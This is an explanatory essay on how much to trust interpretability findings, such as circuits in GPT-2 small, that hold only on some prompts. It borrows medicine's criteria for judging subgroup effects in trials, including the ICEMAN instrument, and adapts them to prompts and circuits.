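# How credible are interpretability findings that hold only for some inputs?

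## What does it mean for a finding to hold only for some inputs?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Training produces the procedures that a language model follows, which no one writes by hand, as millions or billions of numbers. Researchers work backwards from these numbers to something a person can follow. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set the demanding standard that knowledge of the mechanisms should let people predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

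A researcher usually picks a narrow set of prompts and finds a part of the network that seems responsible for the model's answers to them. Often nobody has checked whether that part does the same job on other prompts. Medicine has long had a similar problem with treatments that seem to work only in some patients. Readers can't safely believe or dismiss a narrow finding by default, because it may be real or an artefact of the chosen prompts.

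### Circuits and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to this list, and the running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it through attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads bring information forward from earlier positions, so a head at the end of a sentence can use information about a name near the beginning. MLP blocks work on each position separately and transform the information already there. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

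GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every component adds its output to the same running total, so each component's input is the sum of what the earlier ones produced. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use this fact to draw the model as a graph. The heads and MLP blocks are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges. Because the outputs are added together, a researcher can cut a single edge by subtracting one component's contribution from a later component's input and substituting something else, leaving the rest of the model alone.

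A circuit is a small part of this graph, some nodes and some edges, that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour.

A single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues note, so heads and neurons are not always convenient units. Many researchers therefore look for features, patterns of internal activity that each represent one concept. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as examples for the token "dog". A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activity as a few active features out of many. Features can also be the nodes of a circuit.

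### Activation patching

A component can be active during a behaviour without contributing to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that saying a circuit computes something, or that a feature controls something, is a claim about cause and effect inside the model. Such a claim needs evidence from an intervention.

The usual intervention is activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which their model completes with "Rome". They ran the model on a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower and saved its internal state at the word "Tower" in layer 20. Then they ran the Colosseum sentence and replaced the state in the same layer with the saved one. The model's prediction changed to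 "Paris", so that one state was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

Patching can run in either direction. Copying a component's activity from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs two heads at once, breaking either one destroys the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough on its own, breaking one leaves the behaviour intact, so only the restoring test will find them.

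Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts, which matters more for narrow findings. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark, while replacing the English sentence with an Italian one about the Colosseum locates those that deal with the language. Patching never finds components that treat both prompts alike. The result therefore depends on the choice of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly that patching supports no claim about the model's behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

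### The result that set the pattern

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" naturally continues with "Mary", the indirect object, and even small language models predict this. The task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does it, partly because a very simple procedure would work: collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

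They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Three of the classes roughly match the three steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal on to the name mover heads and steer them away from the repeated name. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Of the other four classes, two help to detect the repetition by a different route, and one makes the correct answer less likely. The last class, backup heads, takes over the copying only when the researchers disable the main name movers.

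The prompts came from templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for different words. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 of them, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to". They filled the name slots from a list of 100 English first names and the other slots from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word was a single token, so that positions lined up across prompts. They also used each template with the first two names in the opposite order. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, circuits traced one prompt at a time fall into two groups according to this order. The templates yield many millions of different sentences, but these follow only 15 patterns. All are in English, and in all of them one of two named people gives or says something to the other.

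Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". When they ablated, or disabled, the attention heads outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

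What the 87% means depends on how they disabled the heads. They replaced each head's activity with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names in the slots. Those sentences contain no repeated name, so the averages contain no information about the answer, but they preserve everything that sentences from one template have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that averages of this kind isolate the circuit that picks the right name, given that a name comes next. They add that a researcher who also wants to find the circuit that predicts a name will come next should set the disabled parts to zero.

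Wang and colleagues also reported a test that their circuit failed. If the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should lower the performance of both about equally. But they searched for exceptions and found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart.

Still, this was the most detailed account at the time of a natural behaviour in a language model. Much later work has followed the same steps of choosing a behaviour, writing templates for it, finding the responsible components by intervention, and reporting how much of the behaviour those components preserve. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, lists indirect object identification among the most studied tasks in the field.

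### Faithfulness

The number at the end of those steps is the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Wang and colleagues used a plain difference, 3.56 against 3.10. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio, which they credit to earlier work by Marks and colleagues:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, which is the model with every component disabled. The function m measures performance on the task; for indirect objects, it is the average logit difference over a set of prompts. The denominator is the performance gap between the empty circuit and the full model, and the numerator is how much of that gap the circuit covers on its own.

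To illustrate the score with invented numbers, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 in favour of "Mary", and the empty circuit still has a difference of 0.5 in the same direction.

| What remains active | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.5 | (3.5 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 0 |
| Circuit P | 2.9 | (2.9 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 0.8 |
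| Circuit Q | 4.1 | (4.1 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 1.2 |
| Circuit R | −0.1 | (−0.1 − 0.5) / 3.0 = −0.2 |

Circuit P recovers most of the behaviour. Circuit Q favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, which is a mismatch, probably because it has lost components that suppress the right answer in the full model. Circuit R does worse than no circuit at all and leans slightly towards "John". Negative scores occur in practice. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) took a circuit they had found on addition problems and ran it on questions about which object is in which box, where it scored −0.17.

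Wang's 87% divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting the logit difference of an empty circuit, so it is not equivalent to an f of 0.87. Any faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher disables, or ablates, the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues tried several reasonable ways on the indirect object circuit, and some gave a typical score well over 100%. A score therefore describes a particular combination of circuit, prompts and ablation method. A transfer test changes the prompts while keeping the circuit and method fixed, and is the most direct check on whether a finding extends beyond the prompts that produced it.

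### Four things people mean by "narrow"

The input subset of a finding is the set of prompts on which researchers made it, or on which they say it holds, such as one template, one topic or one style of question. People call a finding narrow in at least four different situations, which justify quite different conclusions. Telling these situations apart requires knowing whether the full model shows the behaviour on other prompts at all, whether anyone has run the circuit on those prompts, and how the scores of individual prompts are spread around the average.

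Most often, a finding is limited to some inputs because nobody has tested it on others. When Wang and colleagues published, they had measured their circuit's faithfulness only on prompts from their own templates. They did try adding a sentence that repeats Mary's name as well, and found that GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, but they were measuring the full model, not the circuit. Researchers mostly analyse a circuit in the prompt format they used to extract it, according to Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Evidence of this kind supports the claim that the circuit produces most of the behaviour on prompts like these. It doesn't establish whether the model works the same way on other prompts, so dismissing an untested finding as a quirk of its templates goes as far beyond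 the evidence as claiming that it holds in general.

A more definite conclusion is possible when a circuit has been tested on other prompts and has failed. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of objects in boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. A circuit they found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If the model still answers correctly, a drop like that supports the claim that the circuit does not account for the model's answers on the other prompts. The model may or may not be using a different mechanism there, since circuits that look different can compute the same thing, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

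Interpretations of single neurons can fail in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, a language model from Google. On the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they began with dates, and in novels they described people pulling objects out of pockets and bags. The label "song titles" fairly described the neuron's behaviour on the Quora questions but was wrong about what the neuron represents.

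A finding can also fail within its own input subset without anyone noticing, because the published figure is an average. If half the prompts score 1.6 and half score 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, the mean is 0.9 even though the circuit matches the model on none of them. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in the indirect object circuit, which is faithful on average but far off on many single prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that this circuit departs furthest from the full model when the gift is a kiss or a necklace. An average supports a claim only about the mixture of prompts tested, and a different mixture may give a different number. It doesn't show whether the circuit can be used to check the model's answer to a particular prompt.

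Finally, the behaviour itself may occur only on the input subset. Given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with two digits above 41. A prompt about cooking contains no span of years, so it gives a year-comparing circuit nothing to explain and cannot count against it. Evidence from the subset can therefore support the full claim that the circuit is how the model produces the behaviour, as long as the circuit accounts for the behaviour wherever it occurs. The circuit that earlier researchers proposed for this task has done fairly well by that standard. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran it on a million pairs of prompts drawn from the task's sentence pattern, its most likely answer matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases.

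A researcher who defends a narrow finding by saying that the model doesn't show the behaviour on other inputs has to test the full model on those inputs. On the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small gets 92% of the indirect object prompts right and essentially none of the addition problems, so a circuit in that model shouldn't be faulted for failing at addition. Whether a failure counts against a finding often depends on how the researcher worded the claim. If a circuit works on sentences about two people but fails on sentences about three, while the model handles both, the failure counts against a claim to explain how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, but not against a claim to explain only the two-person case.

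## How does medicine decide whether to believe a subgroup effect?

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, and its main result is an average across all participants. Doctors treat individuals, so they want to know whether the treatment's effect differs between, say, older and younger patients. Such a difference is called a subgroup effect, or effect modification, and the characteristic that divides the patients is the effect modifier. Subgroup effects are easy to look for, but the search can easily produce spurious results, as investigators in a large aspirin trial once demonstrated.

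The trial was ISIS-2, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival, which tested a month of daily aspirin in 17,187 people with a suspected heart attack. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) reports that 804 of the 8,587 patients who received aspirin died of vascular causes within the month, against 1,016 of the 8,600 who did not. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis* (Cates) says that the editors of *The Lancet* also wanted a table of results for different kinds of patient. The investigators agreed, on condition that the first line compared patients by astrological sign.

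They calculated aspirin's effect under each of the 12 signs and combined the least promising results. Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it. Among those born under the other ten signs, 654 died with aspirin and 869 without it. The trial report, quoted in SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, described this as a 9% increase in mortality for Gemini and Libra and a 28% reduction for everyone else. Under Capricorn, aspirin appeared to halve the death rate. Most probably, aspirin worked about equally well under every sign and chance scattered the 12 results around the average.

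An equally unreliable result looks much more convincing when doctors take the split between subgroups seriously. In 1978 a trial of 585 people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief stroke-like episode, suggested that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women. Only 179 of the patients were women. The US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998 (Hextrum and Bennett, 2018, *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*). Later trials and meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, failed to reproduce the difference (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*). In the meantime, many doctors withheld a useful drug from women.

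### Testing the difference itself

Claims like this often rest on the plausible but wrong argument that if the benefit was statistically significant in one group and not in the other, the treatment must work only in the first. A small calculation shows why this doesn't follow.

Every estimated effect has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate is likely to differ from the true effect by chance. The estimated effect divided by its standard error is called z. By convention, an effect is significant if z is above about 1.96 or below about -1.96. This corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, meaning that if there were no effect, a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time.

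Suppose the effect is 0.30 in men and 0.15 in women, each with a standard error of 0.10. Then z is 3.0 for men, which is significant, and 1.5 for women, which is not. But neither number answers the question of whether the treatment works better in men. That takes an interaction test, which compares the two effects directly:

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

d₁ and d₂ are the two effects, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors. The difference is 0.15 and its standard error is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14, so z is 1.06 and the p-value is about 0.29. If the treatment worked equally well in both sexes, a gap at least this large would appear in more than a quarter of trials.

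Checking each group separately can also hide a difference between them. With effects of 0.80 and 0.30 and the same standard errors, both groups show a significant benefit, but the interaction test gives a z of 3.5, which is strong evidence that the treatment works better in one group.

A real benefit will often fail to reach significance in a small subgroup, which makes it especially tempting to conclude, wrongly, that the treatment doesn't work there. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* notes that in cancer trials, a lack of significance in one subset of patients doesn't establish that the treatment fails in that subset. It therefore recommends interaction tests, though it concedes that they may have limited power, meaning a limited chance of detecting a real difference.

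But an interaction test is not enough by itself. The quoted ISIS-2 figures have standard errors of 13 percentage points for Gemini and Libra and 5 for the other signs. The formula then gives z = (9 + 28) / √(13² + 5²), or about 2.7, and p is about 0.008, so the astrological subgroup effect passes the test comfortably. This p-value is misleading because the test assumes that the investigators fixed the groups before looking at the results, when in fact they chose the two signs because their results looked bad. There are 66 ways to pick two signs out of 12, so a p-value of 0.008 for the worst pair is not surprising.

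### The five ICEMAN questions

Methodologists have been publishing criteria for judging subgroup effects since the early 1990s. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, counted 30 sets, with between 3 and 21 criteria each. None had been developed rigorously or tried out with users. The instrument they developed to replace these, ICEMAN, began with 36 candidate criteria from the literature. A group of 15 specialists chose among them, and 17 trial investigators, reviewers and journal editors then tried out drafts. The version for single trials has five core questions, some of which need adapting before they can be applied to a claim about prompts and circuits.

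Before answering them, the user has to name one outcome, one effect modifier and one way of measuring the effect. The choice of measure can determine whether there is a subgroup effect. If a drug cuts one group's risk from 20% to 10% and another's from 2% to 1%, it halves the risk in both, so there is no subgroup effect on a relative scale. On an absolute scale, the first group's risk falls ten times as much. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a diabetes trial in which a lifestyle programme showed this pattern across patients at low and high risk.

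Anyone judging a subgroup effect also has to check that the treatment could not have changed the characteristic that defines the subgroup. In one intensive care trial, strict control of blood sugar with insulin seemed to raise mortality among patients who stayed less than three days and to lower it among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the insulin group included some who would have stayed longer without it. This made the comparison with short-stay patients in the other group unfair.

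Each core question has four possible answers, running from those that definitely lower credibility to those that definitely raise it:

| Question | Definitely lowers | Probably lowers, or unclear | Probably raises | Definitely raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators correctly predict the direction? | Clearly after the fact, opposite to the prediction, or biologically very implausible | Vague prediction, or no clear direction | Clear statement of a correct prediction, but no protocol | Correct prediction in an earlier protocol |
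| Does prior evidence support the effect? | It points the other way | Little, none or unclear | Limited or indirect support | Strong support, such as a significant effect in a related trial |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p above 0.05 | p from 0.05 down to just above 0.01, or no test available | p from 0.01 down to just above 0.005 | p of 0.005 or less |
| Did they test few effect modifiers, or correct for the number? | Explicitly exploratory, or more than about 10 without correction | 4 to 10 without correction, or number unknown | 3 or fewer, but no protocol | 3 or fewer with a protocol, or a correction for the number |
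| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | Cut point chosen from the results | Cut point of unclear origin | Cut point set in advance | No cut point, full range of values |

To meet the criterion on direction, investigators must have predicted which way the effect would differ between subgroups. If their protocol says only that the effect "may vary by age", they can claim success whichever way the result comes out. Schandelmaier and colleagues consider this probably not much better than having no hypothesis. In a trial of two drugs for septic shock, the investigators predicted that vasopressin would have a greater advantage in more severe cases. Instead, the relative risk of death with vasopressin compared with the other drug was 1.04 in severe cases and 0.74 in milder ones. Their wrong prediction counts heavily against any claim that vasopressin is better for milder cases.

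ICEMAN has no separate question about biological plausibility, but it matters here. A correct prediction usually means that the investigators had a biological reason to expect the difference, and a biologically very implausible effect gets the lowest answer. The explanation needs to come before the result, because people can usually find a reason for a result they have already seen, and they may have tried several before settling on one. In *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials*, Sun, Briel and colleagues (2012) used an older list of ten criteria, in which biological rationale was a separate criterion under indirect evidence, and found that 54 of 64 claims met four or fewer.

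Prior evidence for a subgroup effect is harder to invent after the fact. One trial found that a low-carbohydrate diet beat a low-fat diet in people who secrete a lot of insulin and did worse in people who secrete little (interaction p = 0.01). An earlier trial had found a similar pattern (p = 0.02), so the support counts as strong under ICEMAN. In a breast cancer trial, by contrast, the drug neratinib seemed to help mainly women whose tumours had hormone receptors, but three related trials had suggested a greater benefit in women whose tumours lacked them.

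ICEMAN uses p-value thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, which are stricter than the usual single threshold. Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that these values are arbitrary and that their experts disagreed about them. They used several thresholds partly to stop readers from relying on the p-value alone, and ICEMAN gives it no more weight than any other answer. A claim with a borderline p-value can therefore be reasonably credible if the other answers are favorable, while a claim supported only by a very small p-value may have low credibility.

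The fourth question is about multiplicity, the rise in false positives that comes from running many tests and reporting the ones that stand out. If no subgroup effects exist and the tests are independent, ten tests at the 0.05 level give a 40% chance of at least one significant result. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.005.

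A trial of surgery to clear narrowed neck arteries reported one credible subgroup effect and one that a later trial contradicted. The protocol named one characteristic that might change the effect of surgery, whether the artery was at least 70% narrowed, and patients with that much narrowing had a lasting benefit. The investigators also examined more than 20 other patient characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found that surgery seemed less beneficial in patients taking low-dose aspirin. A later trial randomly assigned surgical patients to low or high doses of aspirin, and those on low doses did better. The aspirin finding came from the same patients and operation as the first, but it was selected from many comparisons.

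Choosing a cut point can be another, less visible way of running many tests. A variable such as age or time since a stroke has no natural dividing line, so investigators can try several and report the one with the largest difference. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes a trial of the drug piracetam in which the planned comparison was between patients treated within six hours of a stroke and those treated later. When the six-hour group showed no benefit, the investigators moved the line to seven hours. The result there was promising but non-significant, and it led to a second trial. That trial stopped early because success looked unlikely, and its results were never published.

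The user marks a point on a line running from very low to high credibility, based on the worst answers to the five questions rather than a total score. One answer that definitely lowers credibility usually limits the rating to moderate, and two limit it to low, even if all the others are favourable. The line's four regions (very low, low, moderate and high) correspond roughly to probabilities of under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and over 75% that the subgroup effect is real. These percentages are the judgement of the developers, Schandelmaier and colleagues, who have not been able to check them against later trials and doubt there will ever be enough replications to do so.

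### A subgroup effect that scores well

Tranexamic acid is a drug that helps blood clots last. A large trial called CRASH-2 compared it with a placebo in injured patients who were bleeding. The investigators reported that the drug reduced deaths from bleeding when treatment began within three hours of injury, but seemed to increase them when it began later. The relative risk, which is the risk of death from bleeding with the drug divided by the risk without it, was 0.68 for patients treated within an hour, 0.79 between one and three hours, and 1.44 after three hours.

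Schandelmaier and colleagues use this as their worked example. They give the claim the best rating on chance because the interaction p-value was below 0.0001. They also give it the best rating on cut points, because the investigators had set the time bands in their protocol and got consistent results when they repeated the analysis with time as a continuous variable. The claim gets the second-best rating on direction, because the investigators didn't predict in the protocol which time band would do better but stated clearly that they had expected early treatment to work best.

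The other two answers are weaker. The investigators supported the difference only with expert opinion, not an earlier trial. They had planned just four effect modifiers, but for a different outcome, so the analysis counted as exploratory and received the lowest answer on the number of tests. Under the rule about worst answers, that lowest answer limits the overall rating to moderate, which the claim received.

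A moderate rating seems a little harsh. A p-value below 0.0001 would remain significant after the simple correction even for 500 tests, as long as the investigators were honest about what they had tried. The effect also weakens steadily with time rather than varying erratically between bands, and it persisted when the investigators allowed for the other three effect modifiers. But the advice for a moderate rating is to use the separate estimate for each group while noting the remaining uncertainty, and that seems right here. Relying on the average would mean giving the drug to late-arriving patients whom it may harm.

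### How often subgroup claims hold up

Few subgroup claims in the medical literature have this much support. *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of subgroup claims* (Wallach and colleagues, 2017) collected 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 randomised trials. It checked whether the trial's own data supported each claim, and then whether anyone had confirmed it.

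| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Made in the abstract | 117 |
| With a significant interaction test | 46 |
| Of those 46, pre-specified | 13 |
| Of those 46, corrected for multiple testing | 1 |
| Of those 46, with a later attempt at corroboration | 5 |
| Of those 5, corroborated | 0 |

So more than half the claims failed at the easiest step. The zero at the bottom of the table rests on only five attempts. Even if 45% of such findings were real and every attempt on a real one succeeded, all five would still fail about one time in 20. The larger problem is that nobody had made a direct attempt on 41 of the 46 findings.

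A companion study, *Sex based subgroup differences in randomized controlled trials* (Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues, 2016), examined one effect modifier, sex, across many treatments, so it didn't start from claims that authors had chosen to advertise. It found a significant difference between men and women in eight of 109 combinations of treatment and outcome, or 7%, while chance alone would give about 5%. In four cases the first trial had found a significant sex difference, but none of these differences remained significant when later trials were added to the analysis.

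Regulators sometimes approve cancer drugs based on subgroup results. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, examined 379 trials that reported such results. The typical trial tested nine subgroup effects, and only one of the 379 corrected for multiple testing. The investigators of 55 trials made 101 claims of a difference between subgroups, and 29 of those trials reported no interaction test. Using ICEMAN, Sherry and colleagues rated 25 claims as very low in credibility, 69 as low, 7 as moderate and none as high, so 93% were low or very low.

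These ratings measure how well the investigators supported their claims, so a claim can be true even if a missing protocol or interaction test lowered its rating. But later evidence has sometimes confirmed the suspicion. In a stomach cancer trial called ARTIST, adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy made no overall difference but seemed to help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. The investigators had not tested for an interaction or corrected for multiple tests. A second trial recruited only such patients and found no difference between the treatments.

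Bath and colleagues describe five stroke treatments that showed no overall benefit in a first trial but seemed to help a subgroup. For each treatment, a second trial then recruited only that subgroup. None of the second trials confirmed the benefit, counting the unpublished piracetam trial as a failure. Bath and colleagues chose the five as illustrations, so the results don't give a failure rate, but they knew of no stroke treatment for which a second trial had confirmed such a benefit.

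One of the five, glyceryl trinitrate, shows that a subgroup effect with a plausible mechanism can still fail to replicate. The drug releases nitric oxide, which regulates blood vessels and is low after a stroke. Animal experiments had suggested that early treatment worked best, a small ambulance trial had gone well, and in a trial of 4,011 patients the interaction between treatment and time since the stroke had a p-value of 0.031. The investigators had defined the time bands in advance, but time was one of 15 subgroups, which gives about a 54% chance of at least one false positive. In a later trial, 1,149 patients received either the drug or a sham treatment in the ambulance, and the drug showed no benefit.

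### Real differences that trials miss

All of this evidence concerns false positives. The usual objection to strict criteria is that sceptical readers will also reject real subgroup effects, because trials are so poor at detecting them. The arithmetic supports this objection.

Suppose the overall effect in a trial has a standard error of s. If the patients are split into two equal groups, each group has half the patients, so its effect has a standard error of √2 × s. The difference between the two groups' effects then has a standard error of √(2s² + 2s²), or 2s, by the formula for the interaction test. A trial therefore needs four times as many patients to detect a difference between groups as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

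Investigators often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect. If the treatment works three times as well in one half of the patients as in the other, the difference between the halves equals the average effect, but the interaction test has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. A non-significant interaction test from an ordinary trial is therefore weak evidence that the treatment works equally well in everyone. Peto, a strong critic of subgroup claims, also says that standard subgroup analyses may well miss real and important differences.

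Follow-up trials can also miss real subgroup effects. One of the five stroke treatments was surgery to remove blood from the brain. In the first trial, it seemed to help patients whose bleeding was near the surface, with an odds ratio for a poor outcome of 0.69 (below 1 favours surgery). The second trial recruited only such patients, and the odds ratio was 0.86, which was not significant. Bath and colleagues count this as a failure to confirm the effect, but they note that pooling the two trials gives 0.78, which is borderline significant. They also note that a more recent trial of a less invasive operation again suggested a benefit for bleeding in the outer parts of the brain and possible harm for deep bleeding. The subgroup effect may be real but smaller than it first appeared.

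Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN to judge claims that a subgroup effect exists, and they say that claims of no subgroup effect would need different criteria. Yet the lowest part of the scale is labelled "very likely no effect modification". Concluding from poor support that an effect is probably absent requires assuming that most claimed subgroup effects are false to begin with. The track record of such claims makes this a fair assumption when investigators found the subgroup by searching, but it is much less fair when there was a strong prior reason to expect the effect and the trial was too small to test it.

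The recommended default for a doctor who must decide now is to apply the trial's overall result to every subgroup unless there is good evidence against doing so. Peto defends this as often the best guide available, and notes that it still leaves room for individual decisions. If a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, a doctor can tell without a subgroup analysis that high-risk patients gain more from it in absolute terms.

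The default does badly when a treatment works only in a minority of patients. If a cancer drug acts on a target that few tumours have, a trial in unselected patients dilutes its benefit and may find no effect. *Fool's gold, lost treasures, and the randomized clinical trial* illustrates this danger with simulated trials. Something similar nearly happened with drugs that block EGFR, a protein that drives the growth of some lung cancers. *Seeing the Trees From the Forest* traces how the evidence first supported giving them to all patients with advanced disease, then only to people who had smoked little or never, and finally only to those whose tumours carried an EGFR mutation. Researchers reached that conclusion largely through subgroup analyses. The smoking subgroup pointed to a real difference between patients, but the mutation proved more useful for deciding whom to treat.

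## What carries over from patients to prompts, and what does not?

When medical criteria are applied to a neural network, each prompt corresponds to a patient, the intervention (such as disabling everything outside a circuit) to the treatment, and the change in the model's output to the effect. A subgroup effect is a difference in that change between two subsets of inputs. For example, a circuit might preserve most of the model's behaviour on one template and little of it on another. ICEMAN's two preliminary checks and five core questions all have fairly natural counterparts.

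| Medical criterion | Counterpart for a circuit or feature |
|---|---|
| One outcome, one effect modifier, one effect measure | One behaviour, one way of dividing the prompts, one score with its ablation method |
| Treatment could not have changed the subgroup | Prompts sorted by their wording, never by the output after the intervention |
| Direction correctly predicted | A statement in advance of where the circuit or feature should work and where it should fail |
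| Support from earlier trials | The same difference with new prompts, another model or another method |
| Interaction test | A test of the gap between the two subsets' scores, not of each score alone |
| Few effect modifiers, or a correction | A count of the components, features and templates tried, with a correction |
| No arbitrary cut points | A threshold, set in advance, for including a component or calling a feature active |

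Applying ICEMAN to interpretability findings is only an analogy. Schandelmaier and colleagues designed it for randomised trials and meta-analyses, and nobody has validated it for circuits or features, so readers can't convert answers about a circuit into ICEMAN's probabilities. Its questions are still useful where the reasons behind them apply, but prompts differ from patients in ways that change some of those reasons.

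### Prompts are cheap and have no natural population

Recruiting patients is expensive, but a template can produce another thousand prompts in seconds, so small p-values are easy to get. Suppose a circuit preserves 90% of the behaviour on one template and 88% on another, and the scores of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 100 prompts from each template, the interaction test gives a z of about 0.5, far from significant. With 10,000 from each, z is 4.7 and the p-value is below 0.00001, low enough for ICEMAN's best rating on chance. But the gap is still only two percentage points, too small to suggest that the model is doing anything different on the second template.

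The size of the difference therefore matters more than its p-value. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, includes effect size among its criteria. Its *External Validity* specification requires a circuit to recover at least 70% of the behaviour on prompts that the researchers did not use to find it. The absolute size matters too, because recovering 87% of a logit difference of 3.56 is a large effect, while 87% of 0.05 is negligible.

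Prompts are easy to produce in large numbers, so negative results are also more informative than in clinical trials, which often have too few patients. A researcher who compares 10,000 prompts from each of two templates and finds no difference has good evidence that any difference is small.

But more prompts from one template can't replace prompts from other templates. Mechanistic Validity illustrates this with the indirect object circuit's score of 87%, adding an invented 95% confidence interval of 75% to 99% based on 100 prompts. With 400 prompts, the interval would narrow to 81% to 93%. A researcher couldn't tell from either interval if the circuit scored only 61% on a paraphrase. For a claim about how the model handles many phrasings, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of templates, which was 15 for this circuit.

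An average over prompts is also harder to interpret than an average over patients. Trials don't recruit perfectly representative patients, but their patients can be compared with the real population of people who have heart attacks. Prompts have no such population unless someone chooses one. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on sentences about two people and 0.3 on sentences about three, its average is 0.84 on a dataset with 10% three-person sentences and 0.36 on a dataset with 90%. Both averages are correct, and they differ only because the people who wrote the datasets chose different proportions of three-person sentences.

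This undermines medicine's default of applying the overall result to every subgroup. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of the same framework, says researchers should report coverage, the share of tested cases in which a claim holds, and reserve phrases like "main role" for high coverage on a representative set of prompts. That works only if researchers have stated what the prompts should represent. They could choose a population, such as the questions users sent to a chatbot in a given month. Without one, separate scores for each template are more informative than an average.

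### Each prompt is its own control

A patient in a trial receives either the treatment or the comparison, so nobody can observe how that patient would have done on the other. Investigators rely on random assignment to make the two groups comparable. An interpretability researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention and measure the effect on that prompt directly. The two runs can't differ at the outset as two groups of patients can. Researchers can also report the effect on every prompt, so they have little excuse for publishing only an average.

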